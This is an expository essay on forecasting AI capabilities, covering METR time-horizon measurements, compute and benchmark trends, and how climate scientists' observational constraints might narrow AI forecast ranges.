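# Bounding AI progress with simple models fitted to observed trends

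## Two ways to forecast AI capabilities, and what a bound is

A forecast of AI progress estimates what AI systems will be able to do at some future date, or when they will be able to do a particular thing. Quantitative forecasts mostly start from records of compute, which is the number of calculations developers use to train, run or experiment with AI systems, and of measured capability, which is how well the systems do on tests. Both have risen at fairly regular rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts that the research group last updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable ones at a given date) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

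*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a similar regularity in AI capabilities. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. Over the previous six years, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months.

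Forecasters who can all see these records still disagree by decades. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. Part of this gap comes from the choice of milestone. A superhuman AI researcher need only be able to replace a company's research staff, whereas the survey's AGI must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, while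 the median expert gave the survey's similar milestone only a 25% chance by 2039. New information may explain some of the rest of the gap, because the later forecast relied heavily on a METR report that the surveyed experts had not seen.

The disagreement probably has more than one cause. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded that different definitions drive much of it, but that people with similar training often still reach very different conclusions from the same data. Language models drafted their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and researchers checked it.

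### Response models and detailed models

A response model is a formula with few parameters that turns an input, such as time or computing power, into a level of capability. The simplest is a straight line through test scores plotted by date, which has two parameters, a starting level and a slope. A detailed model links many assumptions about how AI progress happens, usually in a simulation. It may include the number of researchers at a company, the compute their experiments need and how much AI systems speed up work on their successors. The AI Futures Model, from Lifland and Halstead's group, has 33 parameters.

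Models of both kinds often take effective compute as their input, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from a fifth of the calculations, the same hardware counts for five times as much. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better hardware, more investment and better algorithms together increase effective compute about tenfold a year, and calls this estimate conservative. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year in January 2026, which gives a combined growth rate of thirteenfold a year at that date. Forecasters can track the hardware part through chip sales and spending. The algorithmic part is much harder to measure, and METR's note lists this as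 one of the two main uncertainties behind any predicted date.

That note also contains a compact response model. It gives the fraction *f* of AI research tasks that AI can automate as

f = σ( v × [log(C × S) − log E] )

Here C is compute and S is software efficiency, so C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, v sets how steeply automation rises from that point, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The note puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, a wide range for a single parameter. The full model has eight parameters, and METR describes the assumptions behind their values as basically educated guesses. A small model can therefore rest on judgement just as a large one does, and its size matters less than how many of its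 parameters the data can fix.

The two kinds of model suit different purposes. A trend line stays close to observations and anyone can check it, but it assumes continuity, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It also captures a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research only to the extent that the loop already shows in the data. A detailed model can represent that loop, and its builder has to write down assumptions that a trend line leaves implicit, but its forecasts are sensitive to those assumptions. Sarma and colleagues cite Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, which compares the compute available for AI with estimates of what the brain uses. They note that modest changes in the biological estimates move the model's dates by decades.

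### Why small differences in slope matter

Exponential growth is easiest to see on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Suppose a time horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months. After t months it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/d

The second equation is a line with slope 1/d, so a straight line on this scale means a constant doubling time, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

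Now take a model with a one-hour horizon and extend two lines from it, one doubling every seven months and the other every four.

| Time elapsed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 11 hours | 64 hours | 5.9 |
| 3 years | 35 hours | 512 hours | 14 |
| 5 years | 380 hours | 32,768 hours | 86 |

After a year, the lines are hard to tell apart because the measurements are so noisy. After five years, the slower line has reached about nine and a half weeks of full-time work, and the faster one about sixteen years.

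The data support both slopes. After METR (2026) revised its test tasks in January, it estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023.

The disagreement looks smaller when measured in dates. A month of full-time work is roughly 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings from one hour, which takes 30 months on the fast line and 52 on the slow one. The lines differ 86-fold in level after five years, but by less than two years in when month-long tasks arrive. An error in the level of a line shifts every arrival date by the same amount, whereas the effect of a wrong slope grows with the distance to the milestone. METR pointed out in 2025 that if every measured horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, arrival dates would move by only about two years.

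### Three meanings of a range

Forecasters attach ranges to their numbers, and the same-looking pair of figures can mean quite different things.

One meaning of "bound" is uncertainty about the fitted line. METR gives its 131-day doubling time an interval of 107 to 161 days. It gets such intervals by refitting the trend many times on random resamples of its tasks and test runs. The spread of the results shows how much the slope depends on which tasks happened to be in the set. Over five years, the slow end of that interval gives growth of about 2,600-fold and the fast end about 137,000-fold. Both figures hold only if the line stays straight.

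A prediction interval covers a future value, such as the time horizon of the best model in December 2027. It has to be wider than the range for the line because individual models land above and below the trend, and each measurement is uncertain. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already out in January, but the estimate of its time horizon that month was 320 minutes with an interval from 170 to 729. More data can make the estimate of the line almost exact, but the next model can still be hard to predict because of the scatter around the line.

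A bound, in the sense most relevant here, is a range that the forecaster thinks an outcome is unlikely to fall outside, given stated assumptions. Often the assumption is a scenario such as "compute keeps growing at this rate", and changing the scenario can move the result further than either of the statistical ranges would suggest. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models growth in time horizon as proportional to growth in compute. When OpenAI's projection of its compute replaces the historical compute trend, the model forecasts that AI will complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. The bound also depends on the model's assumption that AI does not improve its own software in a runaway loop.

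Training compute may not keep growing at its past rate. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI estimates that these will reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027. Leading developers have also expanded their computing capacity faster than the world's stock of AI chips has grown. A separate Epoch AI analysis notes that once they hold a much larger share of that stock, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production. A slowdown isn't certain, because developers could respond by building faster, but a bound is incomplete unless it states the compute scenario it assumes.

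Conditions are easy to lose when a number travels. The survey median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which is a noticeably weaker statement than "experts expect AGI by 2050". (The product of two medians is only a rough guide to what the panel as a whole believes.)

### When past data mislead

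All of these ranges depend on the future resembling the past. Three statistical terms describe how this assumption can fail and how to check it.

A structural break is a date when a trend's level or slope changes, so that earlier data are a poor guide to later values. A good candidate is September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale, has risen by 14 points a year, while Epoch AI estimates a trend of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A forecaster who extended the slower trend for two years would have expected 12 points of progress instead of 28.

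A nonstationary process is one whose statistical behaviour, such as its average growth rate, changes over time, either at a single break or gradually. In METR's January figures, the doubling time is 196 days for the data since 2019, 131 for the data since 2023 and 89 for the data since 2024. The 196-day estimate lies well outside the 107-to-161-day interval for the data since 2023, so the choice of starting date matters more here than sampling error. These estimates call for some caution because they also depend on the choice of tasks. The older task set gave 165 days for the period since 2023. Growth in inputs can change too. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

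An out-of-sample test compares a forecast with data left out of the fit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a trend to AI models from before autumn 2024 and extends it over the models that followed. The forecast was slightly too low, but the test was deliberately harsh, since the cutoff fell just as reasoning models arrived. METR thinks testing its eight-parameter forecasting model on earlier data is probably not feasible, because the effect it describes, AI automating AI research, was minimal before 2025.

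### Narrow ranges and their causes

Ranges can shrink because someone has collected more data. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks in its set that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The improvement is real but smaller than you would expect from the number of tasks, because METR had timed humans on only five of those long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

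Forecast ranges can also shrink because a modeller makes a choice. One parameter of the AI Futures Model sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, and by METR's account, changing it could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. A modeller who fixes that parameter removes two decades from the range without observing anything new. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who built the model, acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about this point.

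The choice of curve has the same effect, and it is harder to notice. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares METR's exponential with an S-shaped curve that levels off. The two give similar projections until about July 2026 and then diverge. In February, when the comparison appeared, a forecaster could have drawn a tight interval around either curve, and the data then available would have done little to show which interval was in the wrong place. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported rapid improvement in public models' abilities relevant to AI research, and growing difficulty in measuring them. Rapid improvement counts against an early plateau, but that evidence arrived only after the curves had diverged. Anyone who has to rely on a forecast before such evidence arrives needs another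 way to tell whether a narrower range reflects evidence or only the forecaster's assumptions.

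## How an observed trend can narrow a range of projections

Climate scientists faced this problem before AI forecasters did. Dozens of detailed climate models project different amounts of warming from the same emissions, but every model also simulates the past, which scientists can compare with the temperature record. If the models that project the most future warming also show the most warming since 1970, the record is evidence about the future, and models that miss the observed trend deserve less weight. Climate scientists call this an observational constraint, and a short formula gives the amount by which it should narrow the range of projections.

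Until its sixth assessment report in 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, typically took its projections directly from model output. That report used historical observations to narrow the projections, according to Ribes, Tessiot and colleagues in *Towards annual updating of forced warming to date and constrained climate projections*.

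### The formula

Let x be the past warming trend in each model and y its future warming. Across the models, x and y have averages x̄ and ȳ and standard deviations σx and σy, which measure how widely the models differ. The correlation r between x and y is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if all the models lie on a single rising line. The straight line that best predicts y from x is

ŷ = ȳ + r × (σy / σx) × (x − x̄)

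This line accounts for a fraction r² of the variance in future warming. The remaining 1 − r² is scatter around the line, and knowing the past trend does nothing to reduce it. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so a perfect observation of the real trend leaves

σ(new) = σy × √(1 − r²)

A correlation of r = 0.8 narrows the range by 40%, because √(1 − r²) = √0.36 = 0.6. Halving the range requires a correlation of about 0.87.

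Real observations aren't perfect. Thermometer errors are a small part of the trouble. A larger part is natural variability, such as the El Niño cycle in the Pacific, which can add to or hide the warming that greenhouse gases cause. If this noise has standard deviation σo, it dilutes the correlation between the observed trend and the future, and r² shrinks to r² / (1 + σo²/σx²). Li, Zwiers and Zhang (2025), in *Should we think of observationally constrained multidecade climate projections as predictions?*, give the resulting formula:

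σ(new) = σy × √(1 − r² / (1 + σo²/σx²))

When the noise is as large as the spread between models, the fraction under the root is 0.64/2 = 0.32, and √(1 − 0.32) is about 0.82. The same correlation of 0.8 then narrows the range by only 18%.

| Correlation r | Perfect observation | Noise half the spread between models | Noise equal to the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 11% | 6% |
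| 0.8 | 40% | 30% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 41% | 23% |
| 1 | 100% | 55% | 29% |

The top row matters most for AI. If the past trend has no relation to the disputed outcome, even a long, accurate record of it can't narrow the range. At r = 0.1, a perfect observation narrows the range by half a percent.

An observation also moves the best estimate. Suppose the models project 3°C of warming on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, and the observed trend is half a standard deviation below the average model's. With r = 0.8 and no noise, the estimate falls by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2°C. If the noise equals the spread, it falls by only 0.1°C.

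Published results are close to what the formula gives. *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming* (Liang, Gillett and Monahan, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.72 between warming from 1970 to 2022 and warming late this century. Using the observed trend narrowed the range for a high-emissions scenario by 28%, compared with 31% from the formula for a perfect observation. Removing the influence of natural swings in the eastern tropical Pacific raised the correlation to 0.83 and made the range 42% narrower than the original, compared with 44% from the formula.

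### What climate scientists have gained from it

An older version of the method, which Hawkins describes in *Constraining projections with observations*, rescales the models instead of weighting them. Scientists simulate the past 150 years several times with different causes of climate change included, for example only greenhouse gases, or only volcanoes and the sun. They find the multipliers that make the combined simulations fit the observed temperatures, then apply the same multipliers to the projections.

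A group that included Hawkins did this in 2013 with six models. Under a moderate emissions scenario, the group projected that temperatures in the 2020s would be 0.35–0.82°C above the 1986–2005 average, compared with 0.48–1.00°C in the models' raw projections. The range moved down but narrowed by only about a tenth. The result was mainly useful as evidence against the fastest-warming models.

Eight years later, *Making climate projections conditional on historical observations* (Ribes, Qasmi and Gillett, 2021) achieved a much larger gain. It used 22 models to form a starting distribution for the temperature of every year from 1850 to 2100, then updated that distribution with annual observations from 1850 to 2019. This is the same calculation as above, but with a correlation for every pair of years instead of a single r. The constrained range was about a third as wide as the original for years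 before 2040 and about half as wide at the end of the century. Under a moderately low emissions scenario, projected warming by 2100 went from 3.2 ± 1.2°C to 3.0 ± 0.7°C. Part of the improvement comes from leaving out natural variability, since the range covers only the warming that greenhouse gases and other outside influences cause.

Each of these ranges applies to a given path of emissions. Li and colleagues project that the average temperature for 2044–2063 will be 0.6–1.1°C warmer than for 1994–2023 under low emissions and 1.2–1.8°C warmer under high emissions. The two ranges don't overlap, so even if observations remove much of the uncertainty about how the climate responds, future warming still depends on how much people emit.

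### Letting one model play reality

Climate scientists cannot yet check projections for 2100 against observations, so they test the method on simulations. They choose one model and treat its simulated past as the observed record. They predict its future from that record and the remaining models, then compare the predicted range with the future the chosen model simulated. They repeat this with other models to find how often the ranges contain the simulated outcome.

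Hawkins noted in the post on the 2013 analysis that nobody had yet tried such a test on that technique. Ribes and colleagues ran one on their own method in 2021, using 66 simulations. Their 90% ranges contained the hidden answer 86% of the time. Most of the shortfall came from one fast-warming model that supplied many of the simulations. When every model counted equally, the figure was 91%.

Li and colleagues used the test to find out which parts of the temperature record narrow the projections. They treated three models, with low, medium and high sensitivity to greenhouse gases, in turn as the real climate. When they used the most sensitive one, data from 1851 to 2023 narrowed the range for 50 years ahead by about 55%. Data from 1981 onwards narrowed it by 36% under high emissions and 43% under low emissions. Data from 1851 to 1900 gave no useful constraint, and more thermometers would not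 have helped, because human influence on the climate was still too weak to show up in global temperature.

The test cannot detect an error common to all the models, because the stand-in for reality comes from the same family as the models that predict it. Ribes, Tessiot and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the models as statistically indistinguishable from the truth and could give biased results if all of them err in the same direction.

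Ranges narrowed with an observed trend may be biased. Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues argue in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming and biased warming-based constraints* that the pattern of ocean temperatures has distorted such estimates. Liang and colleagues attribute a similar distortion to natural variability. Under high emissions, they projected 3.3–5.4°C of warming from the late nineteenth century to 2081–2100 using the unadjusted trend, and 4.1–5.8°C after removing the Pacific's influence from it. Both ranges are narrower than the raw models' range, but at least one is too low or too high.

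Real forecasts offer a little evidence too. In 1999, climate scientists used data from before 1996 to forecast 0.25°C of warming between the decade ending in 1996 and the decade ending in 2012. Myles Allen and colleagues at Oxford later found the forecast accurate to within a few hundredths of a degree, according to the Oxford Martin School's *It's time we sorted out climate 'blips'*. That is one success over 16 years, and projecting warming to 2100 is much harder. Ribes, Tessiot and colleagues calculated what their method would have projected each year from the data available at the time. Its best estimate of warming by 2100 fell by 0.8°C between 1998 and 2014, then rose by 0.2°C after the strong El Niño of 2015–16.

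### When the range stays wide, or should have

The formula multiplies the models' initial spread, so if that spread is too small, the resulting range will be too. To address this, Rowlands, Frame and colleagues built a much larger starting set for *Broad range of 2050 warming from an observationally constrained large climate model* (2012). They varied the physical settings of a single climate model, ran thousands of simulations on participants' computers, and kept the versions that reproduced regional temperature changes since 1961.

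The surviving versions still warmed by 1.4–3°C (a 66% range) by 2050, relative to 1961–1990. The full set ranged from 1.1 to 4.2°C, but that counts every extreme version, so the two widths aren't directly comparable. The upper end of the 66% range was well above that of the standard models at the time, mostly because Rowlands and colleagues had tried a wider range of climate sensitivities. The match with observations also worsened only slowly toward that end, so the data did little to rule out strong warming. A forecaster who began with the standard models would have reported a tighter range without better evidence.

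The correlation itself can be due to chance. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, retested 11 published constraints on how much the planet eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Most relied on observed features of clouds, and all had been developed without the newest generation of models. On those models, nearly all the correlations weakened, and the constrained ranges were 51% wider on average. Schlund and colleagues think this is likely because the newer models represent clouds differently, but some of the original correlations may also have been due to chance.

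When there are few models, there is a serious risk that a strong correlation between past and future arises by chance. Under the standard significance test, 22 independent models with no real relationship between past and future will show a correlation of 0.42 or stronger one time in twenty. Five such models will show a correlation of 0.88 or stronger just as often, and a correlation of 0.88 would appear to halve the range of projections.

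Two unknowns can also offset each other in an observed trend. Besides greenhouse gases, industry emits aerosols, fine particles that mostly cool the planet. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model with strong aerosol cooling and high sensitivity can produce much the same past warming as one with weak cooling and low sensitivity. If aerosol emissions then fall, the two models' projections diverge. Even with a trend that starts in 1975, when greenhouse gases began to dominate, the paper finds correlations of only 0.66 to 0.81 between past and future warming across 31 models. Correlations of that size would narrow the range of projections by about 25–41% if the observation were perfect.

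### Does AI meet the conditions?

The climate results suggest that an observed trend can narrow a range of projections only if scientists can measure what drives the trend, the response to that driver stays stable, and the disputed parameter has already affected the data. None of these studies discusses AI, so what follows is an argument by analogy.

AI forecasters can measure the driver only in part, because algorithmic efficiency is much harder to track than compute. This resembles the aerosol problem. If compute and algorithmic efficiency have both grown steadily, a model that attributes all past progress to compute fits the past as well as one that attributes half to compute and half to algorithms. If growth in compute then halves, the first model predicts that progress will slow by half, and the second predicts that it will slow by a quarter. More data from the years of steady growth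 would not show which model is right.

The assumption of a stable response is also doubtful for AI. Liang and colleagues can use past warming because the main feedbacks in each climate model don't change much over time. AI progress, by contrast, sped up when reasoning models arrived. A forecaster can drop the data from before then, but a shorter record gives a noisier trend, which narrows the range of projections less.

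The third condition matters most, and a forecaster can check it before collecting new data. The forecaster sets the disputed parameter to its lowest plausible value and then to its highest, refits the rest of the model each time, and compares the past values that each fit implies. If the two sets of values differ by less than the measurement noise, the trend can't settle the dispute.

In a toy model of AI speeding up AI research, the rate of progress is 1 + k × a, where a is the share of research that AI has automated and k is the strength of the feedback. If a was 1% in the past, the past rate is 1.01 with k = 1 and 1.10 with k = 10, a difference of 9%. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 extends roughly 20% either side of the estimate, which is far too wide to detect that difference. Adjusting the starting rate to fit the data would remove even the 9%. Once AI has automated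 half of research, the rates are 1.5 and 6, a fourfold difference, and the past data could not be used to tell which model was right. By METR's account this feedback was minimal before 2025, so the AI record up to then is rather like the temperature record before 1900, with too little of the effect in it to measure the effect's strength.

It is less clear how much the observed trend narrows the parameter for whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. The horizon has doubled many times, so any such effect should be visible by now, and METR does find shorter doubling times in recent data. But a single jump when reasoning models arrived would look similar, and several curves fit the data about equally well.

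The models themselves are another problem. Climate scientists have dozens, although Ribes and colleagues point out that these are partly dependent on one another and that the set wasn't designed to cover the full uncertainty. AI forecasters have only a handful of detailed models. If their builders calibrate them all to the same time-horizon trend, the models match it by construction, so σx is close to zero and forecasters can't use the trend to decide which model to believe.

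An observed trend can still narrow some AI forecasts. A model that implies a one-year doubling time since 2023 is hard to reconcile with METR's measurements, so its near-term projections deserve little weight. To estimate the research feedback, forecasters need data from a period when AI does enough of the research to change the pace. Climate scientists also had to wait for useful data. In the tests by Li and colleagues, constrained projections became clearly skilful only with data up to about 2000, but that still left most of a century before the date being projected. If the AI feedback is strong, the data that reveal it may arrive only shortly before the outcome forecasters are trying to predict.

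## Choosing a measure of capability to fit

An observed trend can constrain a forecast only if its measure means the same thing throughout the record. Most AI tests don't meet this condition, unlike temperature, where a degree was the same size in 1900 as in 2000.

The obvious measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which a model's score is the share it answers correctly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics. Guessing yields 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A straight line through the GPT-3 and GPT-4 scores rises by about 15 points a year and would have passed 110% by 2025. An S-shaped curve fits better, but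 it levels off because few questions are left to get right, which isn't evidence that the models stopped improving.

Researchers replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 13.4% when it came out in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026. But these scores don't show how 13% on that test compares with 90% on MMLU. Hard tests also can't distinguish between weak models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

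A long series therefore needs a scale that outlasts any one test. METR builds one by giving models tasks of very different lengths, and Epoch AI builds one by statistically combining many benchmarks.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's current suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours.

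METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically had about four human attempts. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR relied on an expert's estimate. The professionals start without background knowledge of the project. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a new hire or freelancer could do a two-hour task in two hours, and someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

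Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve that relates the model's probability of success, p, to the task's length, t:

p = σ( β × [log h − log t] ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The fit finds two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

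t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, and the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply a β of about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is therefore about a tenth of its 50% horizon, roughly 70 minutes compared with 12 hours.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for how long an AI can work unattended. AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still consistently succeed or fail on many of them. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

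### What METR has measured

The horizon of the best public models rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, according to Kinniment and colleagues. The measurements in between became less precise as the horizons grew. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of 4.9 hours with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, in the copy of METR's data in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For Opus 4.6, the estimate is 12 hours with an interval of 5 to 66. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 with an estimate of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

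The intervals widen because METR can only locate a model's limit if the model fails a fair number of tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. The top of the final interval is 13 times the bottom, a gap of 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days.

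Longer tasks would help, but METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs to attempt one. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. A forecaster who adds it to the older series assumes that a model would have the same horizon on both sets.

METR's changes of method have also moved the estimates, though so far by less than the width of the intervals. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview from the start of January, reported a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Opus 4.5. The revised task suite raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes later that month, and a correction in March lowered it to 4 hours 53 minutes.

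### How much depends on modelling choices

The March correction removed a penalty term that had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, and lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR then published a note on other possible errors in the calculation. The note focused on Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the limit of the task suite and so depended most on assumptions.

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
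|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The first change is odd because better results on short tasks lower the horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. Across the reasonable ones, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on held-out tasks.

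METR's task lengths are noisy. About 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are likely to be ones whose lengths were overestimated, so a model that solves them looks better than it is. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the data, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

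Leaving out the public tasks tests whether a model might have seen the answers in training. Anthropic said it had not trained Opus 4.6 on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the ones responsible for most of the drop in the estimate. Nearly all of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. METR took this as an example of how much a few tasks can matter. It considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any other, including the choice of curve. All the figures in the table lie within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours.

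Some of these errors matter less for a forecast than for estimating a single model's horizon, because an error that scales every horizon equally leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, included the uncertainty in human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%, whereas most of METR's adjustments lower them.

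Errors that grow with task length are worse for a forecaster because they change the slope of the fitted trend. METR's noise correction makes little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 but lowers the latest ones, so applying it would make recent growth look slower. METR may also have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, though ErnestScribbler could not test this. Those people's faster times would make the harder tasks look shorter than they are, which would change the slope too.

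### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human timings. It starts from ordinary benchmark scores and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, uses this equation for the score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ( α_b × [C_m − D_b] )

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is larger for benchmarks where a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score.

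Overlapping tests link models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the difficulty of the easier one is set at zero.

| Model | Score on easier benchmark | Score on harder benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | not tested | −1 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 73% | 5 |

The old model's 27% on the easier benchmark puts its capability one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, and the middle model's 88% puts it two units above, so the middle model is three units ahead of the old one. The middle model's 12% on the harder benchmark puts it two units below that benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 4. The new model's 73% on the harder benchmark puts it one unit above that difficulty, at 5. The new model is therefore six units ahead of the old one, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

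The real calculation does this for all the scores at once, choosing the values that give the smallest total squared error. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. It excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, whose few scores would have only loosely determined how they compare with the rest.

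The equation doesn't determine the zero point or the size of a unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. The paper fixes both by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's published index, which puts GPT-5 at 150, shifts and rescales these numbers, much like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

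The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which isn't always true. Claude models do better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Its estimates of how difficult new benchmarks are are also uncertain, and probably too high at first, because few models have done well on them yet.

Even so, the two measures agree quite closely. The paper converts capability, C, to a time horizon in minutes with the formula exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), which accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, compared with METR's estimate of about 4, and about three hours for GPT-5. Each gain of 0.19 units in C doubles the horizon. Steady progress on the capability scale therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon, which can make progress look gradual on one measure and explosive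 on the other when both describe much the same data.

### The equal-units problem

Claims that AI progress is speeding up depend on comparing the sizes of gains made at different dates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes a claim from a METR report on Anthropic that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR infers that Anthropic made about two years of historical progress in one year. That inference holds only if a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as a point gained in 2024.

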